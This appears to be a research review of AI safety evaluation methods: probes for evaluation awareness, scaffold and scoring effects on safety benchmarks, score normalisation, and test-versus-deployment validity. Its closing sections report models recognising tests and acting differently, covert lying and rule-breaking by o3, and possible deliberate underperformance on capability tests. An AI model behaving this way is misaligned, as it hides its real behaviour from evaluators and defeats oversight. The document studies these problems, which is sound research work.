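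The held-out test could not reveal this because its prompts came from the same sources as the training data. All the casual evaluation prompts came from MuTual, so recognising MuTual was enough to classify 100% of them correctly. Length may also have helped, since MuTual's first lines are shorter than the other prompts and Devbunova matched lengths only for the usual comparison.

Another test in the same study casts doubt on the paired probe. Devbunova gave both probes 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests. Both probes labelled every prompt as deployment, but a general detector of evaluation prompts should have flagged some of them. This does not prove that the paired probe reads the source, because a bare harmful request can look like one from a real user.

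A better test would hold out whole sources. A researcher could train the paired probe on Devbunova's data, then test it on chat messages from a different collection and conversational tests from a different benchmark, presenting both groups in both formats. If the probe relied on ShareGPT's subject matter, it should do much worse on the new messages.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, came closer to this. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They tested the probe on real chats from WildChat and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models, and a random-probe control did not explain the result.

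The probe's direction came from matched pairs, so the probe could not simply have learned to recognise WildChat or MASK. But those two sources also differ in format and subject, so the test does not show that context alone separated them. The figures for the best layer may also overstate how well the probe works, since AUROC fell below chance at several other layers.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test whether models could tell the contexts apart when asked directly. Across 32 runs, the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed prompts, which is no better than guessing. The information might still be present in its activations, so these results do not establish what the paired probe read.

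Nayan and colleagues also trained their own probes on a different set of questions. These probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when the researchers reworded the prompts, which they interpret as evidence that the probes detect a signal of context that does not depend on format. But the reworded questions kept their original meaning, so the probes could still have relied on subject matter. These results also don't show whether a model that recognises a test behaves differently.

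### Copying part of an activation

A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he does not believe them or use them to buy shares.

Causal localisation tests whether a model uses an activation by changing it and checking whether the model's answer also changes. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares this to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same point, copies one variable from the second run into the first, and lets the first continue. If the first run then gives the second run's result, that variable controls the result.

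Language models have no named variables to copy, and the relevant information may be spread over thousands of numbers. Researchers therefore search for a subspace, which is a small set of directions in the activation. They replace only the part of the activation that lies along those directions:

h_new = h(b) + R Rᵀ ( h(s) − h(b) )

Here b is the base input, whose run continues after the change, and s is the source input, which supplies the new values. The columns of R are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying by Rᵀ gives the difference between the two activations along those directions, and multiplying by R turns the result back into a change to the full activation.

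Suppose the base activation is (−2, 5) and leads to the answer "No", while the source activation is (3, 1) and leads to "Yes". If R picks out only the first number, replacing it with the source's value gives the new activation (3, 5). If the model now answers "Yes", replacing the first number was enough to change the answer.

Researchers train R on many such pairs to make the base run give the source's answer as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed on new pairs. High accuracy shows that the subspace can control the answer, but the swap may work through a route the model does not normally use.

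### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) argues that features a model uses to reach its answer should keep predicting whether that answer is correct when irrelevant details change. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to decide whether an item's price lay between two limits. The researchers then changed the currency format without changing the task.

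Two proposed methods use the subspace to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. Counterfactual simulation copies a test input's values in the subspace into several runs that the model already gets right, then measures how consistently the model gives the expected answer. A value probe avoids these extra runs by training a classifier on the subspace to identify the value it encodes. When the classifier's confidence is low, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

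When the currency format changed, the AUROC of an ordinary probe on the prompt's last token fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On MMLU questions without a shift, however, it scored 0.785, below the 0.810 of the model's own confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that MMLU's subjects share little beyond their multiple-choice layout, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them.

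Campos and colleagues tested the idea on code, with mixed results. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. The predictors estimated whether that verdict was right. The researchers changed either the programming language (Python, C++ or Java) or the benchmark. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which contains programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

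The table gives the AUROC for each predictor.

| Model | Predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Model's confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| | Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| | Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
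| gpt-oss | Model's confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| | Ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| | Value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

Causal localisation helped Qwen3-Coder when the language changed. For each pair of languages, Campos and colleagues compared the value probe with the best method that did not use causal localisation, and the probe led by an average of 0.042. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. When the benchmark changed, no predictor transferred reliably in both directions. The advantage of causal localisation also disappeared when the predictors had to judge whether the program was correct instead of whether the model's verdict was correct.

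A subspace can determine whether the model answers "Yes" without helping a probe predict whether "Yes" is right. At some layers of gpt-oss, swaps succeeded 91–95% of the time, but the value probe's AUROC was only 0.52–0.58.

Problem difficulty also confounded the predictors. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe applied to the problem alone, before the model wrote any code, predicted whether the program would be correct with an AUROC of 0.891. A probe that also covered the program scored 0.886. Among programs for the same problem, the first probe's AUROC fell to 0.514. Such a probe can help decide which problems need extra testing, but it cannot choose between two solutions to the same problem.

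Causal localisation also requires an answer that should change when the target state changes, such as a yes-or-no verdict. This makes the method harder to apply to many safety monitors, because the state they target, such as a user's harmful intent, may not determine any single answer.

### Controls a probe should pass

A surface-feature baseline tests whether the text alone is enough to predict the probe's target label. It is usually a classifier that counts words and short phrases, giving more weight to rarer ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both this kind of classifier and always guessing the most common label.

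On many datasets, the text baseline is hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, word patterns alone gave an AUROC of 0.90–0.98 for toxic text and jailbreaks. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), activation probes for flattering or overly agreeable answers beat a word-based classifier by only 0.01–0.03 on Gemma and 0.03–0.08 on Llama. The probes may still detect something beyond word patterns, but with gaps this small, their high scores are not evidence that they do.

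Comparing a probe with a text-based classifier is more informative when the wording is misleading or the data are new. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify the capabilities a request requires, using 220 requests with deceptive surface cues. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text-based classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a word-based classifier did significantly worse than the high-stakes probes on their outside datasets.

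A text baseline can also show when information appears. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene barely beat a prompt-text baseline before the model reasoned, but clearly beat it afterwards. *Why2Speak* also chose each probe's layer without using the test data.

To create control labels, researchers shuffle the training labels, then train the probe again. If it still scores well on correctly labelled test data, something is wrong with the experiment. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used this control on a probe for ten emotions. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With the correct labels, the probe reached 63.6%, but a word-based classifier reached 54.6%, so most of the probe's advantage over guessing was also available from the text.

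Training probes on random subspaces can test whether the chosen directions matter. Campos and colleagues compared value probes trained on a learned six-dimensional subspace with probes trained on random subspaces of the same size. On Qwen3-Coder in a new language, the random-subspace probes scored 0.48–0.61 and the learned-subspace probes scored 0.70–0.75, so the gain did not come merely from using fewer dimensions.

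A confounded probe can pass both the shuffled-label and random-direction controls. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with format as well as with context, and a direction that detects format will easily beat a random one. Devbunova's usual probe would probably have passed both controls.

Crossed designs can expose such a probe, especially if the test uses sources absent from training. However, they only test the confounds researchers think to include. Crossing two properties with two values each takes four groups of examples, while crossing ten takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Researchers therefore have to choose which properties to cross, and the most useful are those the next deployment configuration will change, such as prompt length, layout or the kind of user.

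## How much do behavioural test scores depend on the test setup?

Customers of closed models usually cannot run probes, so they have to rely on behavioural tests. But a behavioural score can also change when the model has not. The form of the questions, the scaffold around the model and the scoring method can each change a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

### Six models in four setups

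Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same questions in four setups. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in their versions of February 2026. The questions came from four safety benchmarks:

- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions about short passages and tests for social bias. Some passages do not contain the answer, and the right choice is then "unknown".
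- TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test has 500 multiple-choice questions in which users describe themselves or their views before asking for an opinion. The safe answer is the one that does not just agree with the user.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.

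In the baseline setup, the model received each question directly. The ReAct scaffold let it reason and use simple tools for up to five rounds. In a multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the model could then revise it once. A map-reduce scaffold split the question into parts and combined the answers.

After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Most of the excluded answers were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Across all benchmarks, the share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 percentage points compared with direct questions (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

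### How map-reduce changes the question

Suppose a passage mentions Robert and Margaret, and a BBQ-style question asks which of them is bad with computers. The options are (A) Robert, (B) Not answerable and (C) Margaret. The passage doesn't say, so B is correct. Map-reduce handles the question in three steps:

1. The model receives the whole question and writes sub-questions, such as "Who had trouble with the computer?"
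2. A separate call to the model, known as a worker, answers each sub-question. The worker sees nothing else, so it has no sign that "Not answerable" is a possible answer.
3. A final call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and chooses a letter.

The workers are therefore answering an open-ended question. If one of them replies "Robert", the final call has to compare that reply with option B. Gringras recorded the inputs at each step of 150 runs, some of which had no answer options to begin with. Options appeared in 75 of the 150 first-step inputs, but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs.

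Gringras tested how much the missing options mattered by adding them to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA this way.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
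| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options probably explain much of the loss for four of the models, although the added instruction may have helped too. Longer reasoning is not the cause, since five models' scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points when Gringras asked them to reason step by step without splitting the question.

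A small comparison suggests that map-reduce need not be so harmful. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's scaffold but only 4 with a version from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. In the LangChain version, workers also see the original question. An operator who uses the first kind of scaffold will get worse answers, but the drop is not evidence that the underlying model has become more biased or less truthful.

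### Multiple choice or free answers

If removing the answer options changes the question, the same effect should appear even when no scaffold splits the questions. Gringras prepared 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and gave them to five models. The questions came from five sets, two of which were controls that do not measure safety: facts about AI and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU.

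| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Multiple choice lets a model guess, which could raise its score on MMLU. Guessing cannot explain the safety results, because there the multiple-choice scores were lower than the open-ended ones. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice sycophancy question shows the model the answer the user would like, while the open-ended version requires the model to write its own.

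The form of the question also changed which model scored best. On multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's view 57.1% of the time and Opus 4.6 42.1%. On the open-ended versions, Opus 4.6 scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 60.0%. On BBQ, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 6.7 points to 2.5.

These differences combine the effects of the format and the scorer. A program extracted the letter from each multiple-choice answer, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the open-ended answers. A few questions also made little sense without their options. Removing three of these from MMLU reduced the gap on direct questions from 8.8 points to 6.0. The results are good evidence that scores from the two procedures are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence about which procedure is closer to real use.

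### Opposite effects on the same questions

Averages over models hid much larger changes. The table gives the share of non-sycophantic answers to the 500 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
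| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Map-reduce removed nearly all of Opus's 38-point lead over Llama 4, but someone who saw only the last row would conclude that it has no effect on sycophancy.

The sub-questions may partly explain this. Some repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, so the workers received the same social pressure as a model that saw the whole question. Opus's sub-questions mentioned such details in about half of its runs, and Llama 4's in about a quarter. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned them and 46.0% of the time when they didn't. But the runs with and without these details contain different questions, so the details may have come up mostly in questions that were already more likely to get a sycophantic answer.

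The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts also affects scores. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared scaffolds that made the same four calls with different instructions. Minimal instructions changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered every model's score, by amounts ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the additional errors were on questions whose passage contained the answer, which suggests that the models had become too ready to answer "unknown". Two products advertised as "multi-agent" could therefore behave quite differently.

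### The choice of scorer

In the main experiment, only XSTest and OR-Bench required judging free text. Gringras used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, after searching for keywords typical of refusals in an earlier version of the study. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

For five exploratory findings, Gringras compared the results from both scorers:

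- Both found a large fall in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, of 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge.
- An apparent 28.6-point collapse in exact agreement became zero with the judge.
- DeepSeek's apparent 14.2-point softening on borderline requests became a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction.
- The share of cases in which sub-calls leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
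- An apparent division of the models into three distinct types held for clear-cut requests but not for borderline ones.

The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five findings. It can misscore long agentic answers by counting reasoning about a request as partial compliance.

A language-model judge also measures safety only indirectly. Opus 4.6 agreed well with Gemini 3 Flash on a sample of the same answers (kappa 0.86), but GPT-5.2 agreed much less on a smaller sample from these benchmarks (kappa 0.49). Even high agreement would show only that two models share a standard. A blinded check by human scorers would be stronger evidence.

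Multiple-choice scoring can fail too. While testing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on facts about AI. The scoring program had counted the word "I", as in "I can determine that", as the answer to a question with options A and B. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. In another case, no model ever chose "unknown" on BBQ because the software had left the answer options out of the prompts, which made the models look severely biased. Reading the raw inputs and outputs revealed both errors, which statistical checks had missed.

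### When "no significant difference" means "the same"

An operator who adds a scaffold wants to know whether the old test result still applies. It is a common mistake to treat the two setups as equal because a test found no statistically significant difference between them, since small tests often miss large differences. On the ten facts about AI, the difference between formats was −1.0 point and not significant, but the 95% interval ran from −16 to +15, so the data are compatible with a severe loss.

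Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If d is the true difference between setups, the researcher then has to reject both of these hypotheses:

d ≤ −Δ and d ≥ +Δ

Running both one-sided tests at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. Gringras set Δ at 2 points in advance. The interval for ReAct ran from −1.19 to −0.30, which is entirely below zero, so ReAct scored significantly worse than direct questions. The interval was also within the 2-point margin, so the two count as equivalent, meaning that the difference was too small to matter by the chosen standard.

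The multi-agent scaffold passed the same test on the pooled data, but the results for individual benchmarks are less reassuring. They are given in points relative to direct questions, and an asterisk marks equivalence.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

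Only four of the twelve comparisons were equivalent. The multi-agent scaffold did much worse on BBQ and better on TruthfulQA, and the two changes largely cancelled out. Its pooled "equivalent" result therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks and would not hold for a service whose users mostly ask BBQ-like questions.

The margin also has to suit the base rate of unsafe answers. An increase of 1.9 points, which is within the margin, is small if 30% of answers are unsafe but nearly triples the number if 1% are.

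### Would other tests rank the models the same way?

Even if a developer tests several setups, the combined score may not carry over to the next one. Generalisability theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, estimates how far it would. It treats the scaffolds and benchmarks in a study as samples from a larger collection, then compares the stable differences between models with the differences that depend on the sample. For a study with n_s scaffolds and n_b benchmarks, the standard coefficient is

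G = σ²_m / ( σ²_m + σ²_ms / n_s + σ²_mb / n_b + σ²_r / (n_s n_b) )

Here σ²_m is the variance between models that holds across all setups. σ²_ms comes from models reacting differently to scaffolds, σ²_mb from models having different strengths on different benchmarks, and σ²_r from everything else. G is close to 1 if a new set of tests would put the models in nearly the same positions, and close to 0 if the positions depend mostly on the choice of tests.

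Gringras estimated G at 0.251, which means the sample-dependent variance is about three times the stable variance. The main source of the sample-dependent variance was that different models did well on different benchmarks. Using 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the estimate only to 0.51.

But the 95% interval for G is wide, from 0 to 0.879, because the calculation used only five models. The estimate was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and zero with the data from before the exclusions. The study therefore can't establish whether a combined safety score is nearly useless or quite reliable, and that uncertainty is sufficient reason not to base a release decision on one.

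The study also found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The scaffold can still matter for a particular deployment, because effects in opposite directions cancel in that average. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst setups were 47.5 points apart. Gringras recommends reporting a table of scores, with a row for each safety property and a column for each deployment configuration.

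### A tested model helped build the test

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Small decisions about prompt layout or answer extraction could therefore have favoured Opus, even though all the models shared the same code. When Opus is excluded, the loss under map-reduce falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. The map-reduce finding therefore doesn't depend on Opus, but comparisons between Opus and the other models need an independent replication.

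Answer extraction affected some of those comparisons. Under map-reduce, the program could not read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers and counted them as unsafe. Leaving them out reduces Opus's loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. Whether to count them depends on the purpose of the test, since an unreadable answer is a failure of the deployed system but is little evidence about the model's bias.

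The scaffolds were also simpler than many commercial ones. ReAct let models use a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, but not the web. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of runs. ReAct's near-zero average effect may therefore not apply to agents that read web pages or change files. Gringras did not test for scheming, cyberattacks or help with weapons, and did not test whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

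### Five ways to make scores comparable

Testing every model in every setup is expensive, so evaluators try to normalise scores, or make them comparable. They use different methods to answer different questions. In the table, a harness is the software that runs a test, including any scaffold.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One fixed harness | Which model does best when all of them get the same support? |
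| Best harness for each model | How well can each model do with support that suits it? |
| Equal budgets | Which system achieves most with a given number of tokens or dollars? |
| Shared anchor items | How do results from different test sets or dates compare? |
| Item response model | Where does each model stand if the tests all measure one ability? |

A fixed harness prevents differences in test code from being mistaken for differences between models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) built a shared harness that runs agent tests on hundreds of machines at once. They used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, and published the logs. They also compared scaffolds within the harness, so standardising the harness doesn't require using a single scaffold. Higher reasoning effort unexpectedly lowered accuracy in most cases,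 so even a setting meant to help can distort a comparison.

A fixed scaffold may suit some models better than others. Testing each model with its best scaffold avoids this but introduces a selection effect. Suppose a model would succeed on 50% of tasks with any of five scaffolds, and an evaluator tries each on 100 tasks. If the errors are independent, the best of the five scores will average about 56% by chance. An equally capable model tested with only one scaffold would average 50% and look worse. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can choose the scaffold using one set of tasks and report the score on another.

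### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, shows how much the choice matters. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each completed level is

score = min{ 1, (human actions / AI actions)² }

An AI that takes 100 actions where a human takes 10 scores 1%. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

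The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, at first ranked models only in one plain harness with the same system prompt, to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. The concern was reasonable, because with a hand-made harness Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew but still scored 0% on an unfamiliar one.

However, the plain harness also removed features that models normally have in use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. On the public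 games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would allow general settings that are open to all API users, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, but he still would not allow harnesses made for the benchmark.

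ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The "standard" harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the "provider adapter" harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. The table gives each model's best score in each harness and the cost of the run. It combines results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with later ones that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

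| Model | Standard | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,100) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% ($5,500) | 98.2% ($1,500) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% ($24,200) | 100% ($4,100) |

The standard score compares models given the same minimal support, while the adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Mixing the two is misleading. For example, comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% would make the older model look far better, although the newer one scored higher in both harnesses.

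The score from the harness closer to a customer's own is more useful to them. If their software keeps the model's reasoning between steps, the standard score understates what the agent can do, including any harm it could cause. The adapter score overstates the agent's abilities if the software discards that reasoning.

### Equal budgets

Cost is part of the result too, since extra time and computing can substitute for ability. But giving every model the same reasoning setting does not equalise their budgets. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost more at low effort, where it scored 17.5% for $38,200, than at maximum effort, where it scored 62.7% for $26,100. With the provider adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

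A spending limit can also determine which harness's results readers see. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* set a $10,000 limit on the cost of the systems shown. Applying that limit strictly to GPT-6.2 Astra would keep the 100% result and drop the 70.3% one.

Two models tested on equal amounts of money may get different numbers of tokens, because token prices differ. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, so the same money buys 25% more tokens. Money is the better unit for a customer choosing a product, or for estimating what an attacker could afford. Tokens are better for studying how a model uses its computation, because a token budget doesn't depend on price, although different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

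Many published comparisons report the models' costs without equalising them. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Fable ran at its maximum setting and Astra one step below its own. Fable's score also covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. The missing tasks probably don't explain the lead, since Fable would have needed to score about 75 points higher on them than on the rest to close the gap. The settings matter more for the cost claim. Mowshowitz notes that on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable leads at its maximum setting but only ties with Astra at the next setting down.

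### Anchor items and item response models

When a test set changes, evaluators can link the old and new versions with anchor items, which appear in both. Suppose one model scores 60% on the old test and another scores 60% on the new one. If the first model gets 70% of the shared items right and the second gets only 50%, the new test is probably easier.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the quality-adjusted price of AI services, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It fits a scale to ten anchor benchmarks, then holds that scale fixed while adding newer benchmarks. An anchor has to link older and newer models and still distinguish recent models from each other. Because models may have trained on an anchor's questions, the method also repeats the calculation with different anchors as a check.

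Anchor questions can link two test sets only if they work the same way in both settings. That is plausible when someone replaces old questions but keeps the same harness. The condition fails if the new harness is a map-reduce scaffold that removes the answer options from the anchor questions as well.

Item response models estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The simplest is the Rasch model, which *Messier* (2026) applied to a large collection of agent results:

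P(model m succeeds on task t) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(β_t − θ_m) )

Here θ_m is the model's ability and β_t is the task's difficulty. The model succeeds half the time when they are equal, and 73% of the time when ability is higher by 1. Models can be placed on the same scale even if they attempted different tasks, as long as enough tasks overlap.

*Messier* kept only the most successful scaffold for each model and benchmark, so the abilities it reports describe models at their best and are subject to the selection effect described above. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) instead rates agents, such as Kimi K2.7 running in the Kimi Code software. These ratings suit a buyer of the whole product, but they don't separate the model's contribution from the software's.

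A more detailed version, used in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), includes a floor for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / ( 1 + e^(−a(θ − b)) )

Here b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is the score expected from guessing, which is 1/k for a question with k options and zero for an open-ended question. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 62.5% on a four-option question and 50% on an open-ended one. Correcting for guessing would help with MMLU, where multiple choice raised scores. On Gringras's three safety tests, it would widen the gap between formats, because multiple-choice scores were already lower than open-ended ones.

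The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index combines benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these numbers have no meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a drawback that comes with combining many benchmarks, and contrasts the index with measures that express ability as the length of task an AI can complete.

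In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that Epoch's index put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Fable 5.2. Astra leads on Agents' Last Exam, but models with different strengths can still have equal overall scores. Including ARC-AGI-3 in an index would also require a rule for choosing between Astra's two scores on it, 70.3% and 100%.

These models assume that a single ability explains an AI model's results, so they also face the measurement invariance problem. A scaffold that made every task harder by the same amount would not violate this assumption. In a Rasch model, the gap between two AI models, measured as the difference in log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), would stay the same. But in Gringras's sycophancy results, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 was 2.05 with direct questions and 0.11 with map-reduce, if the 500 questions are treated as one average item. If each AI model were given a single ability,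 the predicted gap would be an average of these two and match neither.

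## Do behaviour rates measured before release hold in deployment?

A model that behaves unsafely in 1% of test runs may do so at a different rate after release. A different scaffold can change the rate. Users also send requests that the test's designers did not choose, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Replaying real past conversations with a new model reduces the last two problems and gives the developer a forecast to check after release.

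### When a model recognises a test

By 2025, leading models could often tell tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which nine models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from deployment, with half from each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. All the models guessed "test" too often.

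A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a safety measurement only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research found such an effect in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's o3 to stop covert actions such as lying and secretly breaking rules. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the training cut covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, some of the alignment training at least doubled the rate of test awareness. Part of the improvement may therefore have applied only to tests.

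Results like this encouraged the assumption that awareness of being tested makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic has raised a related concern that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

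### The safety validity gap

Nayan and colleagues studied 37 open-weight models from seven families. On chat transcripts, 24 of the 37 distinguished tests from real use better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in earlier work. Training to follow instructions improved detection by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

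To measure the effect on behaviour, Nayan and colleagues defined the safety validity gap:

SVG(S, c₁, c₂) = | S_c₁ − S_c₂ |

S is a safety measure, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The contexts c₁ and c₂ present the same request but differ in how much they resemble a test.

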